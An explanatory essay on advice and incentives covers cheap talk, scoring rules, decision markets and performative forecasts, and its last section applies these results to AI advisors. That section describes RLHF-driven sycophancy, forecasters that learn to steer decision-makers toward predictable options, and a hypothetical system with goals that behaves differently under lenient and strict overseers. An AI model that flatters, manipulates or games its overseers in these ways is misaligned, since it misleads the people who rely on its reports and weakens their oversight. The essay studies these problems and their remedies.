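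In an experiment reported in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022), one participant guessed the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones, and another, the sender, was paid whenever the guess was red. Senders chose a reporting plan in advance, which bound them with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent. In some sessions they could lie about the colour, and in others they could only tell the truth or say nothing. As theory predicts, stronger commitment made reports more informative when senders could lie and less informative when they could not. An official who can publish a flattering test procedure and stick to it, like the one in the persuasion model, may therefore leave the minister knowing less than an official who only chooses whether to show his evidence.

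### Two advisors who disagree

A minister who doubts one official can ask another. Vaccari's *Efficient communication in organizations* examines how to get the truth from advisors who all know the facts, can lie at a cost, and may talk to each other beforehand. It concludes that the decision-maker should, much as in a trial, consult two advisors with opposite aims, one after the other, and let the second hear what the first has said.

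Suppose a minister should build a project if its net benefit is positive and reject it if the net benefit is negative. The works department wants to build and the treasury wants to reject, whatever the net benefit is. Getting the decision it wants is worth €10 million to each advisor, and misstating the net benefit costs an advisor €1 for every €1 of error. The department speaks first. If it advises against building, the minister rejects the project at once. If it claims a positive net benefit, she rejects the project only if the treasury reports a negative figure at least €10 million below the department's.

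Suppose the true benefit is €4 million and the department reports it. To block the project, the treasury would have to report −€6 million. That lie would cost the treasury €10 million, which is all it stands to win, so it confirms the true figure. Now suppose the true benefit is −€3 million and the department reports €4 million. The treasury again has to report −€6 million to block the project, but this lie costs it only €3 million, so it tells it. The department has then paid €7 million for a lie that fails. Because the department can foresee this, it tells the truth, and so does the treasury.

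If the department and the treasury reported at the same time, the minister would need a rule for conflicting reports of +4 and −3. A rule that favoured building would tempt the department to lie when the truth was −3, and one that favoured rejecting would tempt the treasury to lie when it was +4. Two advisors who both wanted the project could agree to give the same false report. Vaccari proves that, among simple arrangements, only public reports given one after the other by advisors who want opposite outcomes always yield the truth, waste no resources on lying and withstand collusion.

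The minister needs two opponents who both know the whole truth and who lose something by lying. If they lost nothing by lying, no claim by the treasury could prove that the department had lied, since the treasury could make the same claim whatever the facts.

### Why more advice can mean less truth

Officials often know different parts of the truth and may face no penalty for lying. A second advisor can then make the first one's advice worse. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) assume that the minister and each advisor hold one rough clue, which is either "high" or "low". A clue is more likely to be "high" when the right sum is larger. On the flood barrier's scale, if the right sum were €210 million out of a possible €300 million, a clue would be "high" 70 percent of the time.

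With n clues, of which h are high, her best estimate is (h + 1)/(n + 2) of the full €300 million. An advisor who reports a low clue as high therefore raises her budget by €300/(n + 2) million. The lie adds €75 million when she has only her own clue and his, and €60 million when a second, honest advisor provides a third clue. Suppose an official wants €35 million more than the right sum. If he tells the truth, the budget is €35 million below what he wants. Lying would put it €40 million above with two clues, so he tells the truth, but only €25 million above with three, so he lies.

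In general, the advisor is honest if a lie would move the decision-maker's choice by at least twice his bias. The largest bias at which he is still honest is €37.5 million if he advises alone and €30 million if another equally informed advisor is also honest. With each additional advisor, a single lie changes her choice less, which makes lying more attractive.

This produces an odd pattern when one advisor is loyal but poorly informed and the other is expert but more biased. While both biases are small, the minister should consult both advisors if the cost of doing so is low. As the expert's bias grows, she should dismiss the loyal advisor, because his presence makes the expert dishonest. She should replace the expert with the loyal advisor only when the expert's bias becomes so large that he would be dishonest even as her only advisor.

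When an election brings in a minister with new aims, the gap between her aims and those of the permanent officials widens. Migrow and colleagues cite Barack Obama's decision to keep George W. Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates, and Jimmy Carter's reliance on inexperienced friends from Georgia. These cases illustrate the pattern without testing it, since presidents have many other reasons for an appointment. The model also leaves out reputation. Migrow and colleagues conjecture that advisors competing for reputation would discipline one another, because the minister could cross-check their reports.

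### What both sides learn beforehand

The minister can also gather public information before she asks for advice, but this information may change what the official wants. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give the example of a spending agency that always wants a larger budget than the treasury does, and wants it most when the economic outlook is good. The agency can learn from a published forecast how much it has to gain from exaggerating.

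Suppose the official wants €18 million more than the minister does in a weak economy and €78 million more in a strong one, and the two are equally likely. If a published forecast reveals which is coming, then under the basic model's limits he can send three different reports in the weak case and none that she can use in the strong one. If the forecast is not published, he expects a gap of €48 million and can send two different reports in either case. The minister's typical error about local conditions is then €65 million, compared with €68 million under full publication.

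If the evaluator also has to do without the forecast, she plans less well. But Jain and Roy show that a treasury can keep the detailed forecast for its own use and publish a vaguer one, since the official's incentives depend only on what he sees. The best published forecast is often partly informative. In their main example, full publication allows five distinct reports after weak news and none after strong news, while the best design allows four after weak news and two after strong news. Some blurring helped in about 40 percent of the cases they calculated, and it reduced the evaluator's loss by up to about 10 percent.

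These results hold when the two sides talk directly and settle on the most informative equilibrium. With an ideal mediator between them, full publication is best. If the minister can commit in advance to a spending rule, it may be best to publish nothing, or only a warning that the conflict is large. Chen had already shown in 2012 that better public news can hurt the person who receives advice.

### When one answer does not reveal the others

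In the basic model, the official knows a single number. Once the minister learns which budget suits him, she can subtract his bias to find the one that suits her. Few technical decisions are this simple. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) study decisions in which knowing the result of one option reveals little about the others. They find that the expert can get exactly what he wants in such cases.

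Suppose the minister can change the operating rules of an upstream dam. The river now runs 10 decimetres above the level she would like. The official, who cares about shipping, wants it only 3 decimetres above that level. Each step away from the present rules lowers the river by 1 decimetre on average, but the actual effects are erratic, and only he knows them. Each step also adds 8 to the variance of the result.

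He recommends the smallest change that brings the river to exactly 3. She knows what he is doing and could go further on her own. If she takes d more steps, her expected loss is

(3 − d)² + 8d = 9 + 2d + d²

This exceeds the 9 she loses by following him, whatever d is, so she accepts his recommendation. He gets the same result as if she had let him decide. Aybas and Callander model the effects as a Brownian motion, a type of random path. They show that with no limit on how far she can go, this arrangement works as long as his bias is at most half the ratio of the variance added per step to the average fall per step. Here the maximum bias is 4. With a bias of 5, she would do better to take one more step. Knowing this, he would distort his advice, and the arrangement would no longer work.

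If the range of possible changes is narrow enough, he can have his way even with a bias above 4, provided it is smaller than the present gap of 10. There may then be no option that brings the river down to his preferred level, in which case he recommends the lowest level available. That level is also the best for her, and going further could only make things worse. Since she cannot tell whether this has happened, she is more reluctant to depart from his advice.

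She still gains a great deal from him. Acting alone, she would take six steps and expect a loss of 64. But the voters will hold her responsible for a river at 3, even though she had no safe way to find the better choice. Outcome accountability makes her want strongly to do better, but it doesn't help her find that choice.

### The price of honest advice over many years

If the minister and her adviser work together for years, she may sometimes have to let him have his way even when she knows the facts. An earlier section explained why a threat never to listen to him again is hard to carry out. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* also works out what she can achieve without that threat. Its example is a customer who relies on a seller's word about quality, and the same numbers apply to the minister and her projects.

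Suppose a third of projects are good, the official wants all of them built, and the minister scores 1 for each right decision and 0 for each wrong one. She averages 2/3 if she always rejects, and would average 1 if the official were honest and she acted on every report. Under efficient agreements that the two would have no joint reason to reopen, her average can approach 5/6 but not exceed it.

At that limit, he always tells the truth, but she still builds a quarter of the projects he calls bad, and half of all projects get built. If he lies, she punishes him by rejecting half of the projects he calls good, while he goes back to telling the truth. She is still right five times in six during the punishment, so she loses nothing by carrying it out and has no reason to forgive him early. If he kept calling everything good, he would get half of his projects built, the same share as when he was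 honest.

Outcome accountability would make this agreement harder to keep, although the article does not include voters. The agreement requires the minister to approve some projects that she knows will fail. If voters may remove her after a failure, she has a reason to stop approving such projects, and an official who expects her to stop has less reason to keep telling her which projects will fail.

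## Paying an advisor for accuracy when advice changes the outcome

Voters can remove the minister for a bad result, but the official who advised her has usually faced no consequences. Parliament could try to change that by asking him for the probability that a project will succeed, waiting for the result, and paying him more the closer his forecast was. The forecasters in the ten-month tournament described earlier answered for their accuracy in much the same way, but they were predicting events they could not affect, whereas the official's forecast influences what the minister builds.

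### A payment that rewards honesty

A *scoring rule* is a formula for paying an advisor based on the probability he stated and what then happened. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, call a rule *proper* if an advisor can never expect to earn more by reporting something other than what he believes. The rule is *strictly proper* if he always expects to earn less by doing so. A flat payment of $5 is proper, but it gives him no reason to be accurate.

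Some plausible formulas are not proper. Suppose the official believes that a barrier has a 60 percent chance of success. Parliament pays him 1 point minus the gap between his forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If he reports 60 percent, he can expect 0.52 points. If he reports 100 percent, he can expect 0.60, so he exaggerates.

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier published in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, solves this by squaring the gap. If the official reports a probability p, he earns

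1 − (result − p)²

If the true probability is q, his expected payment works out as

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The advisor's report affects only the last term, which is smallest when p equals q. If the true chance is 60 percent, he expects 0.76 points for reporting 60 percent, 0.72 for reporting 80 and 0.60 for reporting 100.

The middle term, q(1 − q), is largest when q is one half and shrinks to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. Even an honest forecaster therefore earns more on predictable events. This does no harm as long as he cannot choose which events he predicts.

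### When the forecast decides which option is tried

Suppose the minister can build at site A, where a barrier has a 60 percent chance of success, or at site B, where the chance is 10 percent. Only the official knows these probabilities. The minister asks him for both and builds at the site with the better forecast. Parliament then scores only his forecast for that site, since nobody will learn how a barrier at the other site would have done.

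If the advisor is honest, the decision-maker builds the barrier at A and he expects 0.76 points. If he instead reports 5 percent for A and the true 10 percent for B, she builds at B and he expects 0.91, because a barrier that is very likely to fail is easier to predict. He does not care where the barrier goes, so only the payment gives him a reason to mislead her.

His record will look excellent because he correctly said that B would probably fail, and his only false statement was about A, where nobody built anything to test it. A minister who checks her officials' past forecasts would therefore have good reason to keep him.

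Othman and Sandholm described this problem in 2010 and proved that it affects every *symmetric* scoring rule, including the Brier score, if the evaluator always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule pays for accuracy regardless of which outcomes are good.

The same difficulty arises in a *decision market*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each option, the decision-maker picks the option with the best final forecast, and the market cancels all bets on the others. Each trader earns the amount by which his forecast improved on the previous one.

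In an example by Chen and colleagues, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one third. He earns points for improving a forecast only if the company picks the option it covers. If he corrects only the solar forecast, the company picks wind and he earns nothing. If he also claims that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar and he earns 2/9 of a point for his correction.

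Advisors can learn to do this by trial and error. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulates *decision markets* of this kind, where the agents are programs that adjust their reports to earn more. Most ended up reporting honestly, but some learned to understate particular options in the way Othman and Sandholm had predicted.

### Taking every option some of the time

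The official can hide a lie about site A because the minister never builds there after hearing it. One remedy is for her to give every site some chance of being chosen, whatever he says, and to divide his score by the probability she gave the site she chose.

Suppose she builds at the site with the better forecast 95 percent of the time and at the other site 5 percent of the time. If she builds at the favoured site, he receives his score divided by 0.95, and otherwise his score divided by 0.05. Dividing by the probability of each choice cancels that probability in his expected payment, which is therefore the sum of his expected scores for both sites. He cannot change it by steering her choice. If he reports honestly, his expected total is 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67 points. If he reports 5 percent for A, his expected score for that site drops to 0.46 and the total to 1.37.

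In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash (2011) worked out every scoring rule that is proper for a given way of deciding, including ways that involve chance. Chen and colleagues showed that an advisor strictly prefers to be honest about all the options only if the decision-maker takes each one with a probability above zero.

On average, this lowers the chance of a working barrier only slightly, from 60 to 57.5 percent. But the payments vary widely. The official earns less than 0.9 points if the minister builds at A and almost 20 if she builds at B and the barrier fails. If she built at the worse site only 1 percent of the time, he could earn almost 100.

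The minister must also keep her word to follow the lottery, even though one time in twenty she will have to build a barrier she expects to fail and explain to voters that she chose the site by lottery. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, doubts that people can commit themselves to sufficiently bad choices. If the official expects her to ignore the lottery whenever it picks the worse site, he will again make A sound worse than it is. Holding the minister accountable for outcomes therefore undermines this remedy, because it punishes her for the occasional bad choice that keeps him honest.

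In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), Wang and Pfeiffer propose a way to avoid the lottery. The evaluator asks for forecasts of something she will observe whatever she decides. For example, the official might predict what test drilling will find at both sites. She can then score both forecasts and build at the better site every time. But this helps only to the extent that good drilling results predict a good barrier.

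### Giving the advisor a share in the result

The other main remedy is to pay the official partly for success. He recommends one site and states the value he expects from it. Let U be that stated value and u the actual value, with success worth 1 and failure 0. Chen and Kash give the payment

2Uu − U²

If he recommends A and states 0.6, he receives 1.2 − 0.36 = 0.84 points if the barrier works and loses 0.36 if it fails. His expected payment is 0.36, compared with at most 0.01 if he recommends B. Exaggerating A's chance of success to 0.9 would lower his expected payment to 0.27.

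*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that every proper payment for such a recommendation amounts to giving or selling the advisor shares in the project. Here, each share pays 1 point if the barrier works. The price starts at zero and rises by half a point with each share he buys. He keeps buying until the price equals what he thinks a share is worth. At site A, he stops when the price reaches 0.6, having bought 1.2 shares for 0.36 points in total. The number of shares he buys reveals how likely he thinks the barrier is to work, and owning them makes him want the better site.

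If parliament adds 1 point to every payment so that the advisor never owes anything, the formula equals the Brier score plus a 1-point bonus for success. The table compares his expected payments under this rule and the two earlier ones.

| What he reports | Site the minister favours | Brier score alone | Random choice, score divided by its probability | Brier score plus 1 point for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
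| 60% for A, 10% for B (true) | A | 0.76 | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| 5% for A, 10% for B (false) | B | 0.91 | 1.37 | 1.01 |

For these two sites, any bonus above 0.3 would keep him honest. A bonus below 1 would fail for some other pair of sites.

The bonus has to be larger if the official has interests of his own. If he gains 1 point when she builds at B, the bonus must exceed 2.3. In Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), the decision-maker instead compensates the expert for decisions he dislikes. But to set the compensation, she has to know how much each decision is worth to him.

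With shares, the minister may also learn less than she wants to know. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a proper rule can give an advisor a strict incentive to be honest only about which option is best and what it is worth on average. Suppose one barrier would almost always prevent about half of the flood damage, while another has an equal chance of preventing all of it or none. Both prevent half on average, so the official would lose nothing by describing the safer barrier as the riskier one. A minister who would lose her post after a catastrophic flood needs to know the difference. Parliament could count a catastrophe as especially bad when it defines success, but it would have to do so before the official gives his advice.

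Hudson objects that it is often hard to write down in advance everything the decision-maker cares about. A further problem is that an accountable minister may care about something other than what the public needs. If the official's shares paid out when she won re-election, he would have a reason to recommend whatever the voters wanted to see.

When there are several advisors, none may hold a negative number of shares, because an advisor who profited from failure would have a reason to cause it. A minister who follows this rule cannot pay a critic extra when a project he warned against fails. She also cannot pay her advisors simply for how much they change her mind, as a prediction market does.

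### Forecasts that bring about their own truth

A forecast can also affect the result when there is only one option. Suppose the minister publishes the official's estimate of the chance that the barrier will be ready before winter. Contractors send more workers to a project they expect to finish on time, so each 10 percentage points in the forecast add 2 percentage points to the true chance. If the forecast were zero, the true chance would be 56 percent.

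The only honest forecast is 70 percent, because publishing it makes the true chance 56 + 14 = 70 percent. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a *fixed point*. But under the Brier score, the official gets his best expected score by announcing 77 percent, which raises the true chance to only 71 percent. He accepts a small loss of accuracy to make the result more predictable. This improves his expected score by less than 0.003 points and gives the public a forecast that is more than 5 percentage points too high.

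There may also be several honest forecasts, some much worse for the public than others. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the true probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If a forecaster publishes a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a bank run, the published figure becomes the true probability. Under the Brier score, 10 and 90 percent each earn 0.91, so a forecaster who had to be honest would be indifferent between a bank that is probably safe and one that will probably suffer a run. If he can report anything, he earns the most, 0.946, by announcing that a run is certain, which raises its true probability to 94.6 percent.

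Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem in every case, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-paid forecast is almost never honest. The possible error depends on how strongly forecasts affect the result and how sharply the rule penalizes small errors. A suitable rule can make the error arbitrarily small for questions with two possible answers, provided the forecast's influence is limited, but no rule can do this for questions with three or more. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

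A forecaster who ignores his own influence does better. Suppose he treats the readers' reaction as given and keeps correcting his forecast to match the latest true probability. In the bank example, he ends at 10 percent if he starts below 60, and at 90 percent if he starts above it. Both forecasts are honest, but his starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

If a forecast affects the result only through what the minister does, she can ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines scores for these forecasts based on both the action taken and the outcome. But if she uses the forecasts to choose between the actions, the official can again gain by giving site A a falsely poor forecast.

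### Scoring two advisors against each other

Hudson proposes asking at least two advisors and paying each for being more accurate than the others. With two advisors, each receives his own score minus the other's, so the payments add up to zero. For each option, the minister believes whichever forecast is more favourable.

Suppose two officials both know the true chances of success at A and B. If both report honestly, the decision-maker builds at A and neither official expects to gain or lose points. If one reports 5 percent for A, she still builds there because the other reports 60 percent, and the official who lied expects to lose 0.30 points to his colleague.

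Both advisors might give falsely poor forecasts for A. She would then build at B, where both forecasts are accurate, and each advisor would again expect to gain nothing. But either of them could report the truth about A, get her to build there and expect to win 0.30 points from the other, so this pair of lies is not an equilibrium. Steering her towards a more predictable site raises both scores equally, so the difference between them doesn't change.

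Unlike the shares, this arrangement does not require anyone to say in advance how much each result is worth. Hudson also proves that among symmetric scoring rules, only those whose payments always add up to the same total can make advisors honest while letting the evaluator take her preferred option every time.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions. Networks trained only for accuracy became good at predicting whichever action the simulated decision-maker took, partly by steering her towards predictable ones. Their forecasts for the other actions got worse, and she stopped gaining from their advice. With competitive scoring, both the forecasts and her results kept improving. Competitive scoring also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned to manipulate.

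The proofs assume that both advisors know the same facts. If one knew more about B than the other, he could expect to win points on B and might try to steer the minister towards it, much like the trader who knew the truth about solar energy. Hudson's simulated forecasters sometimes disagreed without becoming manipulative, but the setting was very simple.

The advisors must also have no stake in the decision. Suppose each official gains 1 point when the minister builds at B. If both lie to make A look worse, she builds at B and each gets that point. If one of them tells the truth, she builds at A and he gets only 0.30 points, so both keep lying. Two officials from the same department may well share a stake like this.

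### Who decides whether the advice was good

All these payments depend on someone establishing what happened. It may be obvious that a barrier has collapsed, but it is much harder to tell whether one that still stands was a success. If the official who recommended the barrier also writes the report on how well it worked, he can earn his bonus without having given good advice.

In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) distinguishes advice's influence on the evaluator's decision, which is its purpose, from its influence on the verdict that determines the advisor's pay, which should come only through that decision. Della Penna calls an arrangement that keeps the two apart *settlement factorization*, where settlement means working out what the advisor is owed.

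No verdict is perfectly independent, so the question is how much influence an honest arrangement can tolerate. According to Della Penna, honesty is safe if

m > D + 2Lε

Here m is how much more the advisor earns from honest advice than from any lie under an independent verdict, and D is the most the advisor could gain from changing the decision. L is the difference between the highest and lowest payments, and ε is the largest error in the actual verdict, measured by how much it changes the probability of being judged a success.

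Suppose the official earns 1 point if the verdict is that the barrier succeeded, and nothing otherwise. With an independent verdict, he earns 0.6 points on average for recommending A and 0.1 for B, so m is 0.5 and L is 1. If he also gains 0.2 points when she builds at B, the condition becomes 0.5 > 0.2 + 2ε. He stays honest as long as the chance of a success verdict is off by less than 15 percentage points. The error counts twice because that chance may be too low for A and too high for B.

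A larger bonus can outweigh the advisor's interest in the decision, but it can't make up for a badly distorted verdict. If the verdict is off by 20 points each way, A still looks better than B by 10 points, and he becomes honest once the bonus more than doubles. If it is off by 30 points each way, B looks better than A by 10 points, so a larger bonus gives him more reason to recommend B.

Random audits, in which an independent body sometimes replaces the usual verdict, do more good in that case. With an error of 30 points and the original bonus, the body would have to do this in more than half of cases. The official must not be able to predict or influence which cases are audited, or he would lie in the others.

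Della Penna does not model elections, but the condition suggests that the bonus could fail to reward accurate advice if the minister herself judges the project. The minister chose the project and will lose votes if it looks like a failure. If she calls everything she builds a success, the official earns the same bonus for either site, and his small preference for B decides what he recommends.

She can distort his advice even if he has no such preference. Suppose she has promised the voters a barrier at B, and she judges results at A fairly but results at B generously. If she would call a failed barrier at B a success more than five times in nine, he does better to recommend B. He then panders to her as his grader, and she loses independent advice that might have stopped her from keeping a bad promise.

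When the voters can see that the barrier has failed, she can no longer call it a success, so it is in her interest to say that the advice was poor. An official who honestly gave A a 60 percent chance would see it fail four times in ten, and each time she would have a reason to blame him. If he expects this, he may advise building nothing or recommend only what she has already announced.

Parliament could give the task to an audit office, with criteria fixed before the minister decides. But a separate office is not enough if it relies on the official's own summary or if he can influence the criteria.

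When nobody can observe the result in time, an office might pay each advisor based on how his advice compares with the others'. Della Penna shows that this can also be better than paying a large group according to the decision they produce together. Suppose nine officials each judge a project correctly 80 percent of the time, and the minister follows the majority. One official's vote changes her decision in fewer than 5 percent of cases, so if he earns 1 point for a good decision, he loses less than 0.05 points on average by lying. If he instead earns the point for agreeing with the majority of the other eight, he loses an average of 0.56 points by lying. But this works only if the others are honest, and it fails if they collude or share the same mistaken belief.

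The office could judge a flood barrier by inspections and load tests instead of waiting decades for a flood. The official would then have a reason to recommend barriers that pass inspections, which may not be the ones that hold back the river.

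## Which assumptions hold when the advisor is an AI system

Suppose the minister gives the official's job to a language model, a program that has learned to write from large amounts of text. It has processed every survey of the river, and she asks it whether to build the barrier. She is now an *overseer*, a human evaluator whose advisor is an AI system. The model has no department that grows with the budget and no friends among the builders, so the results about officials may seem irrelevant to it. They carry over if five conditions hold:

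1. The system's reports depend on the effect they are likely to have on the reader.
2. Something in the system or its training gains from her decision, or from her staying in her post.
3. She acts on the reports.
4. The reports and her way of reading them have adjusted to each other.
5. The results become known, and she answers for them.

### A bias that nobody intended

Like the official, an AI system could have a goal, predict how the minister will react to each possible report, and send the one that best serves that goal. But a system without any such goal can also write biased reports because of how developers train it.

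Developers usually train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Human raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how this method can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency to agree with mistaken users.

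Suppose users ask about projects that they wrongly believe to be good. Before this training, the model agrees with them 20 percent of the time and otherwise corrects them. When raters compare an agreeing answer with a correction, they prefer the agreeing one 60 percent of the time. In the standard statistical model of such comparisons, its score is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by

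e^(0.41β) = 1.5^β

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The table assumes that all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another.

| Strength of the training (β) | Model agrees, if raters prefer agreement 60% of the time | Model agrees, if raters prefer correction 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

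The trained model flatters the minister because raters scored flattering answers highly. It may or may not contain anything that represents her or predicts her reaction. Its reports depend on their effect on readers only in that similar reports affected earlier readers. How common the problem is depends on the raters and the reward model. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to questions containing a mistaken belief, and answers that agreed with the belief scored higher for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

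An AI system trained for approval leans towards whatever its reader already seems to think, whereas the official in the basic model always wanted €15 million too much, whoever the minister was. It is closer to Mutluer's advisor who likes to be followed, whose advice is worthless if he knows the minister's opinion. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes a policymaker who asks an AI system about a strategy she favours and gets a confirmation that looks objective because the system has left out the evidence against it. Such agreement earns high ratings wherever checking the truth would take the reader too much effort. Like the minister with Mutluer's advisor, the policymaker would do better to ask without revealing what she hopes to hear.

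Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that flattery gets worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because she may hold the mistaken belief that a good answer would correct. This would apply to an overseer whose own ratings train her advisor.

A system that did pursue high ratings might flatter too. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models a system that can represent how much its raters value agreement, but not the other things they care about. If its feedback favours agreement, the system infers that agreement raises its ratings, and flattery is its best response given that belief.

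### No stake in who holds the post

In the models of Di Maggio and Tomori, the official told the truth about a bad project because its failure could have removed a minister he wanted to keep. An AI system normally gains nothing from keeping her, so the manipulation effect has no counterpart here. No rating in its training depends on whether she wins the election, and it will write reports for her successor just as readily. Even a tiny gain from a false report is therefore enough to make the system give one.

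Two exceptions are possible but speculative. The company that sells the system might want to keep a minister who likes its product in office, and might train the system to help. A system with goals of its own might also achieve them more easily under a lenient overseer than a strict one. It would then act like the friendly official when advising a lenient overseer and like the hostile official when advising a strict one.

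A developer could also create the missing motive by rewarding the system whenever the minister keeps her post. But in Tomori's model, an official who gained too much from a minister staying in office hid good projects from her if she cared little about her post. A system trained to protect its overseer might also hide good projects, and might learn to write reports that shift the blame for her failures.

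If the barrier fails, the ministry can replace the AI system as well as the minister. This is the best reason to think that honesty can survive without the manipulation effect. Developers and customers keep the models whose advice works and drop the others, so selection could favour true reports even though no system cares about being kept. But this requires someone to trace the failure back to the report. Nobody had to do this in Tomori's model, because voters punished the minister and that hurt the official too.

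How well selection works depends on when people judge the reports. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that a rater who judges advice on the spot has to guess how things will turn out, and the advice can make her guess too hopeful. If she first sees what happened, the advice can no longer improve her rating in this way. Real results may take too long, so *RLHS* proposes showing raters simulated ones. These can come from the AI system's own model of the world, provided the simulation does not use the advice. In tests with simulated customers, training on ratings made after seeing simulated results made advice more useful, while training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but left the customers worse off.

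A simulation can easily show a customer that her new television lacks the resolution she wanted. It is much harder to simulate how a flood barrier will hold up over thirty winters. Suppose a false but pleasing report earns 1 extra point in training, and a failure that comes to light loses 2. Training then favours truthful reports only if more than half of failures come to light in time to count, and for a flood barrier almost none would.

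### Competition between AI advisors

A minister could test several systems and pick the best instead of waiting for failures. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can give her honest advice even if every system is biased. In one example, a doctor consults AI systems financed by drug companies. Each system is meant to help patients but also favours its sponsor's drugs.

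Suppose two construction firms each offer the minister an AI advisor. Each firm gains whatever she gains from her decision, plus 1 point if it wins the contract and minus 1 if its rival does. The bonus and penalty cancel, so the average of their payoffs equals hers. She tests both systems and uses the one that leads her to better decisions.

Suppose both systems slant their advice, and she ends up worse off than she would with an honest system. If either firm offered an honest system, she would choose it and gain. Because the firms' payoffs average out to hers, at least one firm must gain too when she does. That firm would switch to the honest system, so the original situation was not an equilibrium. In any equilibrium, she does about as well as she would with a single honest system.

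The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' interests comes close to the reader's own. Collina and colleagues expect this to get easier as more systems become available, since training errors that scatter around the right target tend to cancel out. A preference for agreement shared by all raters would not cancel out, because it would bias every system in the same direction. Two systems that are both biased towards building would not help the minister either. She must also be able to predict how well each system will serve her, which is difficult if she approves only one barrier in her career.

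Selection by results can therefore do some of what the manipulation effect did, and it works best when results are quick and numerous. It is weakest for the kind of decision that may determine the outcome of an election.

### When the reader is not the one in the theory

The models also assume that the minister draws exactly the right conclusion from each report. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) treats such a reader as an upper limit. This reader works out the probabilities that the system's wording really conveys, applies Bayes' rule and makes the best choice. The lower benchmark is someone who decides without the report, so the gap between their results shows how much the report could be worth to a real person.

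Real readers may believe too much or too little of what an AI system tells them. Fluent text can look competent without being accurate. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that this shifts the burden of checking onto the user, whom it treats as a principal delegating a task to an agent.

The damage from trusting a system too much depends on the decision. If a system favours a budget €15 million too high and chooses its figures expecting the minister to believe them, the result is the same as letting the official set the budget, which gave her a smaller loss than the best equilibrium of the basic model. But if she trusts a system that calls every project good when only 40 percent are, she builds them all and loses 0.2 points on average, whereas she would have lost nothing by ignoring it. If the system were honest, she would lose 0.4 points by ignoring its reports.

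### Whether the two sides have adjusted to each other

In an equilibrium, the official knows how the minister interprets his reports, and she knows how he writes them. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) points out that current language models have not been trained in the game they are playing. A model's behavior comes from its training text and its raters, and stays fixed until the developer retrains it.

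It can help the overseer if the AI system is fixed, because it would not react to her corrections. In the basic model, subtracting €15 million from the official's figure failed because he added another €15 million. If she knew from past cases that a fixed system's cost figures ran €15 million too high, she could subtract that amount and get the true cost. Flattery would be much harder to correct for, since the error would change with how she phrased her question. And once the developer used her reactions to train the next version, the two sides would start adjusting to each other again.

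Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, study what happens when the system keeps learning. They replace the official in the basic model with a simple learning program. The program keeps a table with a score for every combination of state and message, and nothing in the table represents the minister or her beliefs. After each report, the program moves the relevant score towards the payoff it has just received. It usually sends the message with the highest score but occasionally tries another at random.

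If the program's payoff matches the decision-maker's, it learns to inform her even when its first messages carry no information. With 21 possible states, which would be €15 million apart on the barrier's scale, she always ended up with at least 98 percent of what full information could give her. In the main simulations, the program never learned to tell her everything. While it is still trying messages at random, she reads each one cautiously, and it learns to exaggerate to compensate. When Calvano and colleagues phased out the random messages very slowly, the program nearly always learned to tell her everything.

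Now suppose the program's payoff is highest when the minister spends €30 million too much. When the right sum is €120 million, the program by chance sends the message it normally uses for €135 million. She spends about €135 million, the payoff is better than usual, and the program sends that message more often. She notices that the message now covers smaller sums too and spends less when she sees it, so the program switches to the next higher message. Calvano and colleagues prove that this cycle never ends if the bias is more than half the distance between two neighbouring states. In their simulations, the program used the same message for many of the highest states. For lower states, the message used for each state kept changing, but at any moment the minister could learn nearly everything about the state from the message.

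Both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of the basic model when the biases corresponded to €30 million and €60 million. But this minister always knows how the program is currently using its messages, or at least learns faster than the program does. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a slower reader would learn less, and that communication might even collapse. They chose a very simple program so that they could analyse it, and a language model is far more complicated.

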